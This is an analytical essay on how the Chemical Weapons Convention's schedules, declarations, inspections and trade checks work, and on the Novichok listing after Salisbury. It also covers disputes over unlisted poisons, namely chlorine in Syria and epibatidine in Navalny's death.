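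The negotiators included these plants because of their equipment. American regulations, reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, state that the purpose is to identify facilities capable of producing warfare agents or their precursors, and the British guidance of 2016 refers to their "versatile production capabilities". A plant that makes both pesticides and drug ingredients has reactors, pipework and staff that can switch between products. A list of chemicals would not identify such a plant if it had so far made only harmless ones.

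Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine get a lower declaration level because many warfare agents contain at least one of them, such as phosphorus in nerve agents and sulfur in mustard gas. A plant that handles these elements safely has some of the experience a weapons programme would need. NACWC calls such sites "PSF-plants", after the chemical symbols of the three elements.

This category narrows the gap between the ban and the lists by giving the OPCW the locations of these plants and a right to inspect them. A government that wanted tonnes of an unlisted agent would need a factory, and a commercial plant with suitable equipment might already be on the OPCW's register. Without the category, inspectors would have no routine reason to go there. But the declarations for these sites contain little detail. They give the location, the main activities, the approximate number of plants and a broad range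 for total output, and they need not name each product. Inspectors check the declaration and look in particular for Schedule 1 chemicals, so they spend much of their time looking for listed chemicals even though the plant is open to inspection because of what else it could make. They might also fail to recognise a new agent.

### A thiodiglycol plant as it grows

Thiodiglycol is used in some inks and is also a precursor of mustard gas. Suppose a small firm makes 700 kilograms of it in its first year and sells it all to ink manufacturers. That amount is below the one-tonne threshold for a Schedule 2 precursor, so the Convention does not require anyone to declare it, although national law may. The purpose test still applies to all 700 kilograms.

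The firm wins a new customer and plans to make six tonnes the following year. It must report its plans to the national authority in advance, because the state's declaration of anticipated Schedule 2 activity must reach the OPCW 60 days before the year begins. A second declaration, due within 90 days of the end of the year, covers the year's actual activity. Together they identify the site and its owner, describe the plant and its production capacity, and give the amounts of thiodiglycol made, used, imported and exported. They also state its purpose by recording whether the firm used it on site, sold it within the country or exported it, and if so to which countries.

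At six tonnes, the site is on record but not yet open to routine inspection. In the third year it makes 12 tonnes, which is above the ten-tonne threshold for routine inspection. According to NACWC's guidelines on declaration forms, a site above this threshold receives its first inspection within a year of its initial declaration and may be inspected again later. The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice, the inspection may last up to four days, and no Schedule 2 site has to accept more than two inspections a year.

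Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant. They look at where raw materials arrive, the reactors and pipes, the storage tanks and the waste treatment, and they go through production and sales records. Suppose the firm began the year with one tonne in stock and made 12, so it has 13 to account for. If its invoices show nine tonnes sold to ink makers at home and two exported, the tanks should hold two. If they held only half a tonne, the firm would have to explain the other 1.5 tonnes, perhaps with a record of a spoiled batch. Inspectors also check that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, which in this plant would mainly mean mustard gas, and whether the equipment is suited to making an ordinary ink ingredient.

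The customers' declarations provide another check. An ink maker that uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year exceeds the one-tonne threshold and must file its own declaration, though it need not expect inspectors at that amount.

The firm would have the same duties at 300 tonnes as at 12, because there is no further threshold above ten, although its size might affect how often inspectors chose to come. It could not escape inspection by cutting output for a year, because the threshold in the treaty text from FAS applies to output in any of the previous three calendar years and to planned output for the next. The Convention's monitoring is much looser for unlisted chemicals. If the firm switched from thiodiglycol to an unlisted sulfur compound on the same equipment, it would have to declare production only above 30 tonnes, instead of one.

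### What inspectors found in 2024

The latest full set of figures comes from the OPCW (2025), in its report on implementing the Convention in 2024.

| Category | Declared sites | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share of inspectable sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
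| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

Inspectors also visit plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, which account for more than four-fifths of declared sites and two-thirds of inspections. But the schedules determine how much attention a site gets. A Schedule 2 site was about six times as likely to be inspected as a plant making unlisted chemicals, and the average inspection took 18 inspector-days at a Schedule 2 site, compared with about eight at the unlisted plants. At the 2024 rate, a plant making unlisted chemicals could expect a visit about once in 32 years.

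None of the 200 inspections recorded an "uncertainty", meaning a doubt about compliance that the inspectors could not settle. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended that the site's declaration include more information. Because of errors in declarations, three teams went to plants in the unlisted category that were not open to inspection. Inspectors took and analysed samples on six visits, and otherwise relied on documents, interviews and what they could see.

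These figures are good evidence that states open their plants to inspectors and that declared sites are mostly used as their owners say. They also show that the paperwork is often incomplete, which routine visits can correct. They are weak evidence about whether anyone is secretly making weapons, because the Secretariat can pick only from sites that states have declared, and even a declared plant is unlikely to be visited in any one year. If ten of the 4,441 inspectable plants in the unlisted category were hiding something, and the Secretariat picked its 137 with equal odds for each, there would be about a 73 per cent chance that it visited none of the ten that year. After five such years, the chance that it had missed all ten would fall to about 21 per cent. A government could accept the risk of a visit during a short, secret production run, but would have to worry about it if it planned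 a permanent programme. Inspectors who did visit one of the ten plants might still find nothing.

The number of visits also depends on money and politics. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019. The total fell to 82 and then 80 during the pandemic and had not fully recovered by 2024. In a statement to the Conference, India (2025) noted that only 210 were planned for 2026 and urged the Secretariat to restore the old level in 2027. Even 210 now looks doubtful, because the OPCW is short of money. In *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and that it would pause operational activities in December.

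Late declarations also weaken the system, because inspectors cannot check a plant against a declaration they have not received. In a separate report on declarations, the OPCW (2025) found that 68 of the 88 states with something to declare for 2023 had met the deadline. The other 20 filed by the end of 2024, some up to nine months late.

### When exporters and importers disagree

Trade can be checked without sending an inspector, because every shipment between two member states involves a government on each side. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1. A member may transfer these chemicals only to another member, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and as a rule both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days beforehand. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the Convention. They may export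 Schedule 3 chemicals to such countries, but only if the buyer's government certifies what the chemicals are for and that they will not be re-exported. According to the OPCW's figures for 2024, seven members reported such exports, which went to three of the four UN member states outside the treaty.

These restrictions help enforce the ban and give governments a commercial reason to join the Convention. An ink maker in Egypt, for example, cannot buy thiodiglycol from a firm in Germany until Egypt joins.

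The exporter's and importer's declarations should match, because they describe the same goods. For Schedule 1 they nearly always do, and both governments had notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers that states declared for 2023. Discrepancies are much more common for Schedules 2 and 3, where they affected 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold in 2023, or 70 per cent. Eighty-nine states were involved. The trade is large, at about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals.

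Most of these mismatches probably have mundane explanations. If the thiodiglycol firm's two tonnes left port in December and arrived in January, the two governments could report them for different years. A customs office might file the shipment under the wrong code, or an importer might not realise that a trade name referred to a listed chemical. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Convention's member states also had no agreed understanding of "import" and "export", and in 2008 the Conference tried to fix this by defining "import", for declaration purposes, by the physical movement of the goods. Fifteen years later most large transfers still did not match, so vague definitions can only have been part of the problem.

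The contrast with Schedule 1 suggests that volume and procedure explain much of the rest. Two governments can easily track a few dozen small consignments that both announce in advance, but they find it much harder to add up a year's commercial trade afterwards and reach the same total.

The 70 per cent figure shows that the trade check is too noisy to reveal a diversion by itself. It does not mean that weapon-makers are diverting chemicals, and the OPCW's report does not suggest that they are. A diversion of a few tonnes would look much like the hundreds of clerical errors until somebody traced the shipment, and 567 cases are a lot to trace. Still, the comparison gives investigators somewhere to start. If two governments disagree about 40 tonnes of a named precursor, an official can ask both for the invoices. If the chemical were on no schedule, neither government would have had to declare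 the shipment to the OPCW.

### Does the list become the ban?

People who check products against the schedules every day may start to treat them as the whole ban. A compliance officer, for example, may conclude that any chemical not listed is allowed. If ministries think the same way, the ban will in practice cover only the listed chemicals, and chemists who want to evade it will know exactly which ones to avoid. Graham Pearson was already complaining in 2002 of a trend towards narrowing the Convention's scope.

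The Annex on Chemicals rules out the argument that a poison is lawful because it is unlisted. Its introduction to the schedules states that they "identify chemicals for the application of verification measures" and that, under Article II, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) takes the same position on a current case. After five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin on no schedule, the Director-General told the Council that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon.

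The schedules serve mainly for verification, but they also restrict what states may do. Schedule 1 limits how much of its chemicals a state may hold and allows them for fewer purposes, and the trade rules for Schedules 2 and 3 forbid some sales that Article II alone would allow. These restrictions add to the ban and don't make lawful anything that Article II prohibits, so the ban still applies to chemicals that are not on the schedules, though their owners may have less paperwork.

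A treaty's wording cannot stop officials from forming bad habits, and the objection has real force against a government that criminalises only the acts the schedules mention. Getting rid of the lists would not help, because its officials would still not apply the purpose test, and they would no longer have a register of plants or any trade figures to question. A better remedy is to put both the purpose test and the schedules into national law. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 defines a chemical weapon by purpose, as Article II does, and separately requires a licence for Schedule 1 chemicals. Under that Act a person can commit a crime with a substance no official has heard of, and a laboratory that wants to work with sarin knows beforehand that it needs a licence.

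## How Novichok agents came to be listed

The schedules did not change for the Convention's first 23 years. In June 2020, Schedule 1 gained four entries, three of them for Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Member states added the Novichoks only after someone had used one in an English city. They appear not to have adopted or formally proposed any change to the schedules since, so this is the only evidence of whether the lists can keep up with new weapons.

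### Why the original lists left them out

Soviet chemists began developing Novichoks in the 1970s, in a secret programme called Foliant. Costanzi and Koblentz, a chemist and a specialist in biodefence, write in *Updating the CWC* (2020) that Western governments knew of the programme and the agents by the 1990s. Those governments could have proposed adding the agents to Schedule 1, but had two reasons not to. A proposal would have shown Moscow what Western intelligence services knew and might have exposed how they knew it. It would also have published a description of a new class of nerve agent, which other governments or terrorists might then have tried to make. Costanzi and Koblentz cite no official statement of these motives, though governments were unlikely to issue one.

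Any public list of dangerous things can also help people who want to misuse them. Companies and customs officers need to read the schedules to apply them, but anyone looking for a weapon can read them too. The governments that know most about a new weapon often learned of it from spies or defectors, whom they could expose by describing it. Public lists therefore tend to omit some of the newest dangers, even when some officials know about them. The general purpose criterion avoids this problem because it made holding Novichoks as weapons illegal without anyone having to name them.

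Secrecy about Novichoks offered less protection after around 2008, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme and later exposed it, published a book with what he said were the structures of several of the agents. No state proposed listing them for another decade.

Uncertainty about the facts was part of the reason. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), a UNIDIR report by Alexander Kelle, recounts that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board examined the subject in 2011 and could confirm nothing. Published accounts disagreed about what the agents were, and there were no verifiable data on how toxic they were, how to treat exposure or how to detect them. Kelle, who was a policy officer at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, says the position was no better when the Board looked again in 2018. Governments with better information had not made it public,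 so the Board lacked the evidence it would have needed to recommend a listing.

Some Novichoks were already on the schedules by accident. Kelle points out that a broad Schedule 2 entry for a family of precursors covered several of the chemicals that states later proposed for Schedule 1. The entry did not cover the agent used in England.

### Salisbury and Amesbury

On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. Britain asked the OPCW for technical help, and on 12 April the organisation reported that independent laboratories had found the same chemical as British scientists. The laboratories could therefore identify the chemical before it was listed, although it helped that Britain could tell them what it had found.

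The attackers had left some of the agent in a perfume bottle. Charlie Rowley picked up the bottle, and on 30 June his partner, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed its contents on her wrists at his home in nearby Amesbury. She died on 8 July, but Rowley survived.

Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2018 that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either by design or because it had lost control of its own materials. It later charged Russian intelligence officers and set up a public inquiry into Sturgess's death under a retired judge, Lord Hughes. Hughes went further than the government had in 2018 (Hughes, 2025, *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report*). He concluded that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation, and he called the evidence of a Russian state attack "overwhelming" (L'Orient Today, *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-spy, UK inquiry says*). He also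 traced the agent to Russia and thought the agent in the bottle most likely came from the same batch as the poison used on the Skripals (Chemistry World, *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*).

Russia has always denied involvement and dismisses the accusations as anti-Russian propaganda. It also denies ever researching or producing Novichoks. The inquiry's report has a closed section, so outsiders cannot judge all the evidence behind its findings. The OPCW's laboratory results are independent of the British government, but they establish only what the poison was, not who used it.

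### A shortcut for changing the lists

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out two ways of changing the treaty. To amend the main text, a third of the members must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all members, at least 97 of 193, must then vote in favour, and any one member can block the amendment by voting against it. Every state that voted for the amendment must also ratify it.

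Changes to the schedules follow a simpler procedure that doesn't require ratification. Any member may send a proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to work out its consequences. The Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adopting or rejecting it. The recommendation stands unless a member objects within the next 90 days. If one does, the Conference decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members, unless the Council recommends another period or the Conference sets one.

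An uncontested proposal can therefore take effect in about 360 days: 90 for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 for states to prepare. A single objecting state can delay a proposal until the Conference next meets, which may be most of a year away, but cannot veto it.

The table compares these deadlines with the progress of two rival proposals made after Salisbury. Most of the dates come from the Conference's final decisions, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

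| Step | Time allowed | Joint proposal by Canada, the Netherlands and the United States | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal received | None set | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December (day 59) | 29 January 2019 (day 60) |
| Council's decision | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019, in favour (day 90) | 25 February, against (day 87) |
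| Objection | 90 days from the recommendation | 9 April, by Russia (day 85) | 9 April, by Burundi (day 43) |
| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019, adopted | 27 November 2019, adopted without its fifth element |
| Entry into force | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The officials met every deadline, though often with little or nothing to spare.

### Two proposals and one gavel

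Guatemala was the first member to raise the possibility of changing the schedules, at a Council meeting on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft changes. Neither step started the formal procedure, which requires a member state to submit a proposal, and Kelle thinks the governments calling for action had not fully grasped this. In July the Scientific Advisory Board advised members to consider whether the schedules needed changing. The three Western states submitted their proposal in October, more than seven months after the Salisbury attack.

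The joint proposal covered two very broad families of Novichoks. Kelle multiplies the options at each variable position (880 × 880 × 386,760) and gets about 300 billion possible chemicals, not counting some further variations. Russia's proposal had five elements. The first two covered only seven chemicals, all of which fell within the joint proposal's families. One of the seven was the Salisbury agent, which Russia denied ever having made. The other three elements covered chemicals that the joint proposal left out.

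The OPCW did not publish the Russian proposal. Its contents became public in August 2019 because the US Department of Commerce asked American companies whether the additions would affect their business. Governments can protect a secret by leaving a chemical off a list, since they can hardly add it without telling the firms that will have to comply.

Russia argued that the joint proposal was too broad, because some members of such large families might not be very poisonous, and also too narrow, because two families did not include all the agents that states had developed. Its mission in The Hague also called the proposal politically motivated. The technical criticisms had some merit, and independent researchers shared the concern about missing agents. The OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019) records that on 14 January the Council recommended the joint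 proposal by consensus, but that Russia "disassociated itself" from the consensus, which put its disagreement on record without blocking the decision.

The Council considered the Russian package on 25 February. The Secretariat had concluded that four of the five elements met the guidelines for Schedule 1 but the fifth did not. *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) cites a Canadian diplomat as saying that Russia refused to remove the fifth. The Council voted down the whole package, and the Russian embassy blamed "politicized causes".

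That vote exposed a gap in Article XV. The article covers cases where the Council recommends adopting or rejecting a change, but not one where it votes down a recommendation to adopt and takes no further action. The Secretariat treated the vote as a recommendation to reject and started the 90-day period for objections. Russia protested in its *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019) that the Secretariat had no authority to interpret the vote, and that the Council had failed to perform its function. The dispute stopped mattering on 9 April, when Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package and Russia objected to the joint proposal, which sent both to the Conference.

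Russia then proposed merging the two texts, but the Western sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the fifth element, which had no prospect of enough support. The dispute ended on 27 November. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), which Richard Guthrie wrote while observing the Conference for a coalition of non-governmental organisations, reports that no delegation asked to speak and that the chair adopted both proposals together in a few seconds, to applause from the delegates.

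### How long it took

The new entries took effect 826 days after the Salisbury attack, or about two years and three months. It took 226 days for any state to make a formal proposal, another 407 for the Conference to adopt it, and 193 more for notification and the waiting period.

Russia's objection delayed the listing by about eight months. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal would have been approved in mid-April 2019 and taken effect around mid-October, still 19 months after the attack. Most of the delay came from the time governments took to make a proposal and from the treaty's waiting periods. The Conference could have shortened the last waiting period but kept the standard 180 days, which gave states time to change their laws. A treaty that set numerical limits on AI would probably have to revise them much faster.

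These figures also make the system look faster than it was because they count only from the attack. The Convention opened for signature in January 1993 without listing the Novichoks, and adding them took 27 years. Diplomatic procedure took up only the last twenty months of that delay.

Reporting took even longer. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), governments had to notify transfers of the new chemicals from 7 June 2020. If a state was already working with them at an undeclared facility and planned to continue in 2021, it had until 2 October 2020 to declare the facility. The first annual reports on past work were due on 31 March 2021, more than three years after the attack, and covered only activity since June 2020.

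The entries did not require states to report facilities that had closed before the entries took effect. Former Soviet scientists say they developed Novichoks at a research centre in Shikhany. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it, Russia announced plans to demolish the site, giving as its reason that it had finished destroying its declared stockpile. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if the demolition was complete by June 2020, the amendment would not require Russia to declare the site. Other parts of the Convention already required states to declare past weapons programmes, and Britain accused Russia of breaking those rules for years. An earlier listing would have added a duty to report, but a government that denied having the programme might have ignored that duty too.

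The listing still had practical benefits. Kelle notes that the OPCW has since added data on some of the new chemicals to its reference database, which helps inspectors and laboratories recognise them. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, added Novichok precursors to its own list, whereas the Convention's four new entries cover only finished agents.

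### What the new entries cover and leave out

Two of the four entries are the broad Novichok families from the joint proposal, the second of which includes the Salisbury agent. The third entry names one more Novichok. The fourth covers two families of carbamates, nerve agents that are chemically unrelated to Novichoks but act on the same enzyme in the nervous system. The United States studied them during the Cold War but did not turn them into weapons. The last two entries came from Russia's proposal so, leaving aside the element that Russia withdrew, the rivalry between the two sides led to a longer list than either had first proposed.

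Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the amendment but found three gaps in it. They argued that the entry for a single Novichok should cover that agent's whole family, because a weapon-maker could otherwise use a close relative. The amendment also omitted another Novichok family described in Mirzayanov's book, and many carbamates that do not fit the two listed families. They recommended a survey to find these carbamates.

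They published this in April 2020. That August, less than three months after the new entries took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Germany, where doctors treated him, asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW reported that the agent resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was on no schedule, and that it combined features of two of the new entries. That combination fits the missing family that Costanzi and Koblentz had described.

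Navalny recovered. In 2026 five European governments concluded that a different unlisted poison had later killed him in prison. Russia at first proposed that an OPCW team visit to help clarify the 2020 case, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia for an explanation. Russia replied within days with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's view, did not address their questions, and it accused four of the governments of misusing the treaty for political ends. By November 55 members were asking for an explanation, but none requested a challenge inspection.

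### Longer lists or a clearer principle

Costanzi and Koblentz would close the gaps with broader family entries. The Navalny case is good evidence for their method, since they found an important gap from published sources before anyone was known to have exploited it. The old Schedule 2 entry accidentally covered some Novichoks, which shows that a broad family entry can catch weapons its drafters did not have in mind. Broad entries also ease the problem of secrecy a little, because a reader can't tell from an entry with 300 billion possible members which few would make good weapons.

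But a family entry covers only variations on a chemical core already recognised as dangerous, so an entirely new type of poison falls outside it. Each addition must also go through Article XV, and the first attempt took nearly twenty months from proposal to entry into force. A broad Schedule 1 entry could also include a harmless and useful compound, which would end nearly all trade in it. That risk seems small for Novichoks, for which the Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful uses, but it could be serious for other families. Kelle also thinks that officials without chemical training will need software to apply family entries.

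Kelle accepts that the schedules are useful for verification, but he takes the Navalny case as proof that no list will be complete. He recommends that the member states reaffirm the general purpose criterion and clarify that it covers more than the use of poison between states at war. The negotiators of the 1980s were thinking mainly of armies, but the recent Novichok attacks were assassination attempts. He fears that if governments come to see poison as a convenient way to kill individuals, the wider taboo against chemical weapons could weaken. The OPCW has widened its attention before, in December 2001, when its Council set up a working group on terrorism, which the Convention's text does not mention.

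A declaration of this kind would cover every poison and require no government to reveal what it knows. But it would add no reports, inspections or laboratory data, and it would not help officials work out what a suspicious chemical was for. It would also address a point that was hardly in dispute after Salisbury, since Russia denied involvement and did not argue that the agent was unlisted. A government that denies using poison could sign such a declaration without changing its behaviour.

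The two remedies are compatible, but the broader entries would probably achieve more. They would give licensing offices, exporters and laboratories something new to act on, whereas the general purpose criterion already applies to every agent a declaration could mention. Neither remedy would have done much to stop the Salisbury attackers, who were breaking the ban anyway and had no reason to declare what they carried.

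Broader entries also have a better chance of being adopted, because the Conference can approve them over a member's objection. Kelle hoped that states would agree on his declaration around their Review Conference in May 2023, but these conferences try to reach their conclusions by consensus, and they failed to do so in both 2018 and 2023.

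## Whether the ban reaches chemicals that no list contains

The two most important disputes about unlisted weapons involved chlorine and epibatidine, and schedule entries for broader families of chemicals would not have covered either. Chlorine is an element that almost every country uses in bulk, and epibatidine is a rare frog toxin unrelated to the listed nerve agents. Neither is on a schedule, so killing someone with either breaks the Convention only because of the general purpose criterion.

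OPCW investigators found that Syria's former government had dropped chlorine on its own people, and five European governments have accused Russia of killing Alexei Navalny with epibatidine. Syria's former government and Russia both denied doing so. Russia also argued that the OPCW should not be discussing epibatidine at all.

### Why chlorine is on no schedule

Chlorine is not on Schedule 3, though it seems as obvious a candidate as phosgene, which is. A chemical that fits the guidelines is not added to the list automatically.

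The negotiators most likely left chlorine out because the industry is so large. Factories make tens of millions of tonnes a year for plastics, solvents, bleach and water treatment. If chlorine were on Schedule 3, every site producing more than 30 tonnes a year would have to declare it, and nearly all would be open to inspection. The negotiators also had little military reason to include chlorine, since armies by then had nerve agents that kill in far smaller amounts. Chlorine also falls outside the category for unlisted organic chemicals, because it contains no carbon.

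Inspectors would have learned very little if chlorine had been listed. If a plant makes 200,000 tonnes a year, ten one-tonne cylinders are 0.005 per cent of its output, and its annual declaration would look the same whether they went to a waterworks or an air force. Syria was outside the Convention until 2013, so before then listing would have required foreign exporters to get a certificate from its government stating what the chlorine was for, but a government that wanted the gas as a weapon could have signed one anyway.

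### Chlorine cylinders in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in October 2013, and reports of chlorine attacks began the following spring. In April 2014 the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but not to identify who was responsible. By the end of the year the mission had concluded with a high degree of confidence that somebody had used chlorine as a weapon in three villages.

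The use of chlorine is difficult to prove because the gas soon disperses and many of the compounds it leaves behind also have ordinary sources. The investigators therefore combined laboratory results with interviews, hospital records and examination of the cylinders and the places where they had landed.

Once investigators had established the facts, the law was simple to apply. They did not need a written order to prove a hostile purpose, because dropping chlorine on a town from a helicopter serves no permitted purpose. In resolution 2209 of March 2015, the UN Security Council condemned the use of toxic chemicals such as chlorine as weapons in Syria. Russia voted for the resolution, so it accepted at the time that the ban covered a chemical on no schedule.

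Finding out who was responsible took longer. Every side in the war had access to chlorine, so identifying the gas did not show who had used it. The use of helicopters to deliver it pointed to the government, which had them, because there was no good evidence that the rebels flew any. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, which blamed government forces for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate in 2017.

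The members of the OPCW then gave the job to their own Secretariat, by 82 votes to 24, at a special session of the Conference in June 2018. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team has attributed seven incidents, one involving sulfur mustard to the Islamic State group and the other six to the Syrian air force. Two of the six involved sarin, and the table lists the four that involved chlorine.

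| Date of attack | Place | Casualties the team counted | Team's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | 35 injured, dozens more affected | January 2026 |
| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah, at a hospital | At least 30 affected | April 2020 |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | At least 12 affected | April 2021 |
| 7 April 2018 | Douma | 43 killed, dozens more affected | January 2023 |

The report on Kafr Zeita came more than nine years after the attack. The OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026 that the team had found that a military helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder, which struck a cave system outside the town. The Fact-Finding Mission had earlier identified an industrial chlorine cylinder there. Syria's new authorities gave the investigators access to the country and to documents, which the old government had refused. The team bases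 its findings on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

The former Syrian government denied ever using chemical weapons and accused its opponents of staging attacks. Russia said that rescue workers had staged the scene at Douma. In an engineering assessment leaked in 2019, OPCW inspector Ian Henderson argued that someone had more probably placed the two cylinders at Douma by hand than dropped them from the air. The OPCW's attribution team later examined this possibility with outside experts and rejected it. Henderson's dissent is a reason to read the Douma evidence carefully, but it does not affect the other three cases. The new Syrian government's cooperation over Kafr Zeita also makes it harder to believe that the attacks were generally staged.

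Russia also objects to the team's existence. Its representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that identifying culprits "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention" (TASS, *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons*, 2025). The objection has some basis in the text, since no article expressly empowers the OPCW to name a guilty state. But the Verification Annex requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons, and the Conference has a general power to promote compliance. Most of the members that voted in 2018 thought these provisions gave the OPCW enough authority.

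### The accusation over Navalny's death

Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Russian authorities said that he fell ill after a walk and died of natural causes. On 14 February 2026, the foreign ministries of Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that European laboratories had "conclusively confirmed the presence of epibatidine" in samples from his body. The five countries were also reporting Russia to the OPCW for breaching the Convention, according to the Associated Press (Lawless, 2026, *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*).

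In their statement, the governments said that the presence of the toxin was "conclusively confirmed" but that poisoning was "highly likely" to have caused Navalny's death, according to Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'* (2026). They based their case against the Russian state on means, motive and opportunity, noting that the toxin does not occur naturally in Russia and that Navalny was in a Russian prison.

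Wild frogs in South America carry epibatidine. Chemists studied it as a painkiller but abandoned it because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. The Director-General told the Council that it is more toxic than VX, a nerve agent on Schedule 1. A laboratory may lawfully hold a small amount for research, but research cannot explain why the toxin was in a prisoner's body.

There is much less published evidence than in the Syrian cases. Honeyman and Heslop (2026), in *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, describe the finding as an attribution by governments, not a formal OPCW investigation. Navalny's associates had samples smuggled out of Russia. The laboratories have not published their methods, and no one has published evidence of how well the samples survived storage and transport. Honeyman and Heslop call this a material limitation, though they consider the circumstantial case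 for state involvement substantial. If the toxin was in Navalny's body when he died, accidental poisoning is hardly credible.

Russia focused on these gaps. In his *Statement by the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (2026), Tarabrin complained that the five governments had not said who took the samples, how they reached the laboratories or what the tests showed. In another statement at the same session, he suggested that someone in the West might have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples. He also disputed the motive, arguing that Navalny was already serving a long sentence and out of public life, and denied that only Russia had access to the toxin.

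The request for test results is reasonable, and the accusers could meet much of it by giving the remaining samples and their handling records to laboratories that the OPCW trusts. Tarabrin offered no evidence that anyone had tampered with the samples. Russian officials also made independent checking harder by keeping the body from Navalny's family for eight days and never releasing a full forensic file. Outsiders therefore have good reason to suspect the Russian state but cannot verify the central laboratory finding.

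### Does a toxin belong under another treaty?

Russia sent the OPCW a note rejecting the accusation, and its first legal defence was about jurisdiction. According to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026), Tarabrin told TASS that the OPCW was the wrong place even to discuss such poisons because the Biological Weapons Convention governs them.

That treaty does cover epibatidine. Barry de Vries, an international law researcher at Giessen, points out in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) that its ban extends to toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so it applies whether the poison came from a frog or a laboratory. States have long read the ban as including use, although Article I does not mention it. The five governments said that Russia had broken both treaties.

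Tarabrin's argument works only if toxins fall solely under the biological treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives several reasons to think they don't. Epibatidine fits Article II's definition of a toxic chemical, which applies regardless of origin. De Vries concludes that most toxins are subject to both treaties, because toxins made by living things are still chemicals. The Director-General had reached the same conclusion in his 2 March reply to the five governments.

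The schedules support the reading that the Convention covers toxins. Schedule 1 includes ricin, which comes from a plant, and saxitoxin, which comes from microscopic organisms in the sea. If the Convention excluded toxins, neither could be listed, and Russia could not have accepted the duty to declare them. Under Article XIII, nothing in the Convention limits the obligations that states took on under the Biological Weapons Convention, so the drafters expected the two treaties to overlap.

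Russia's argument would be stronger if it used the principle that a specific rule takes priority over a general one, since the biological treaty names toxins and the chemical treaty covers them as part of a much larger class. But lawyers mainly need that principle when two rules conflict, and here both treaties forbid the same act, so a state can obey both.

Listing epibatidine would not answer Tarabrin's argument, which therefore also differs from the claim that an unlisted chemical is lawful. Russia came closer to that claim in a note about Navalny's first poisoning, which the OPCW circulated in November 2021. Russia stressed that the agent Germany reported was not in the Annex on Chemicals, but used this to question the laboratory findings and asked how the substance had got into the samples.

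Russia's own complaints against Ukraine also depend on a broad reading of the ban. In March 2026 Tarabrin told the Council that Ukrainian attacks on factories and storage tanks had released ammonia and sulfuric, hydrochloric and nitric acids. None of these is on a schedule, so the OPCW would have no reason to consider such complaints if the ban covered only listed chemicals. Whether the attacks used chemical weapons depends on their purpose, because an army that bombs a factory to stop production may release a poisonous cloud without intending to use it as a weapon.

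The choice of treaty matters because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a complaint under it goes to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. If Tarabrin were right, a government accused of murder with a toxin would face a weaker procedure than one accused of murder with a synthetic nerve agent.

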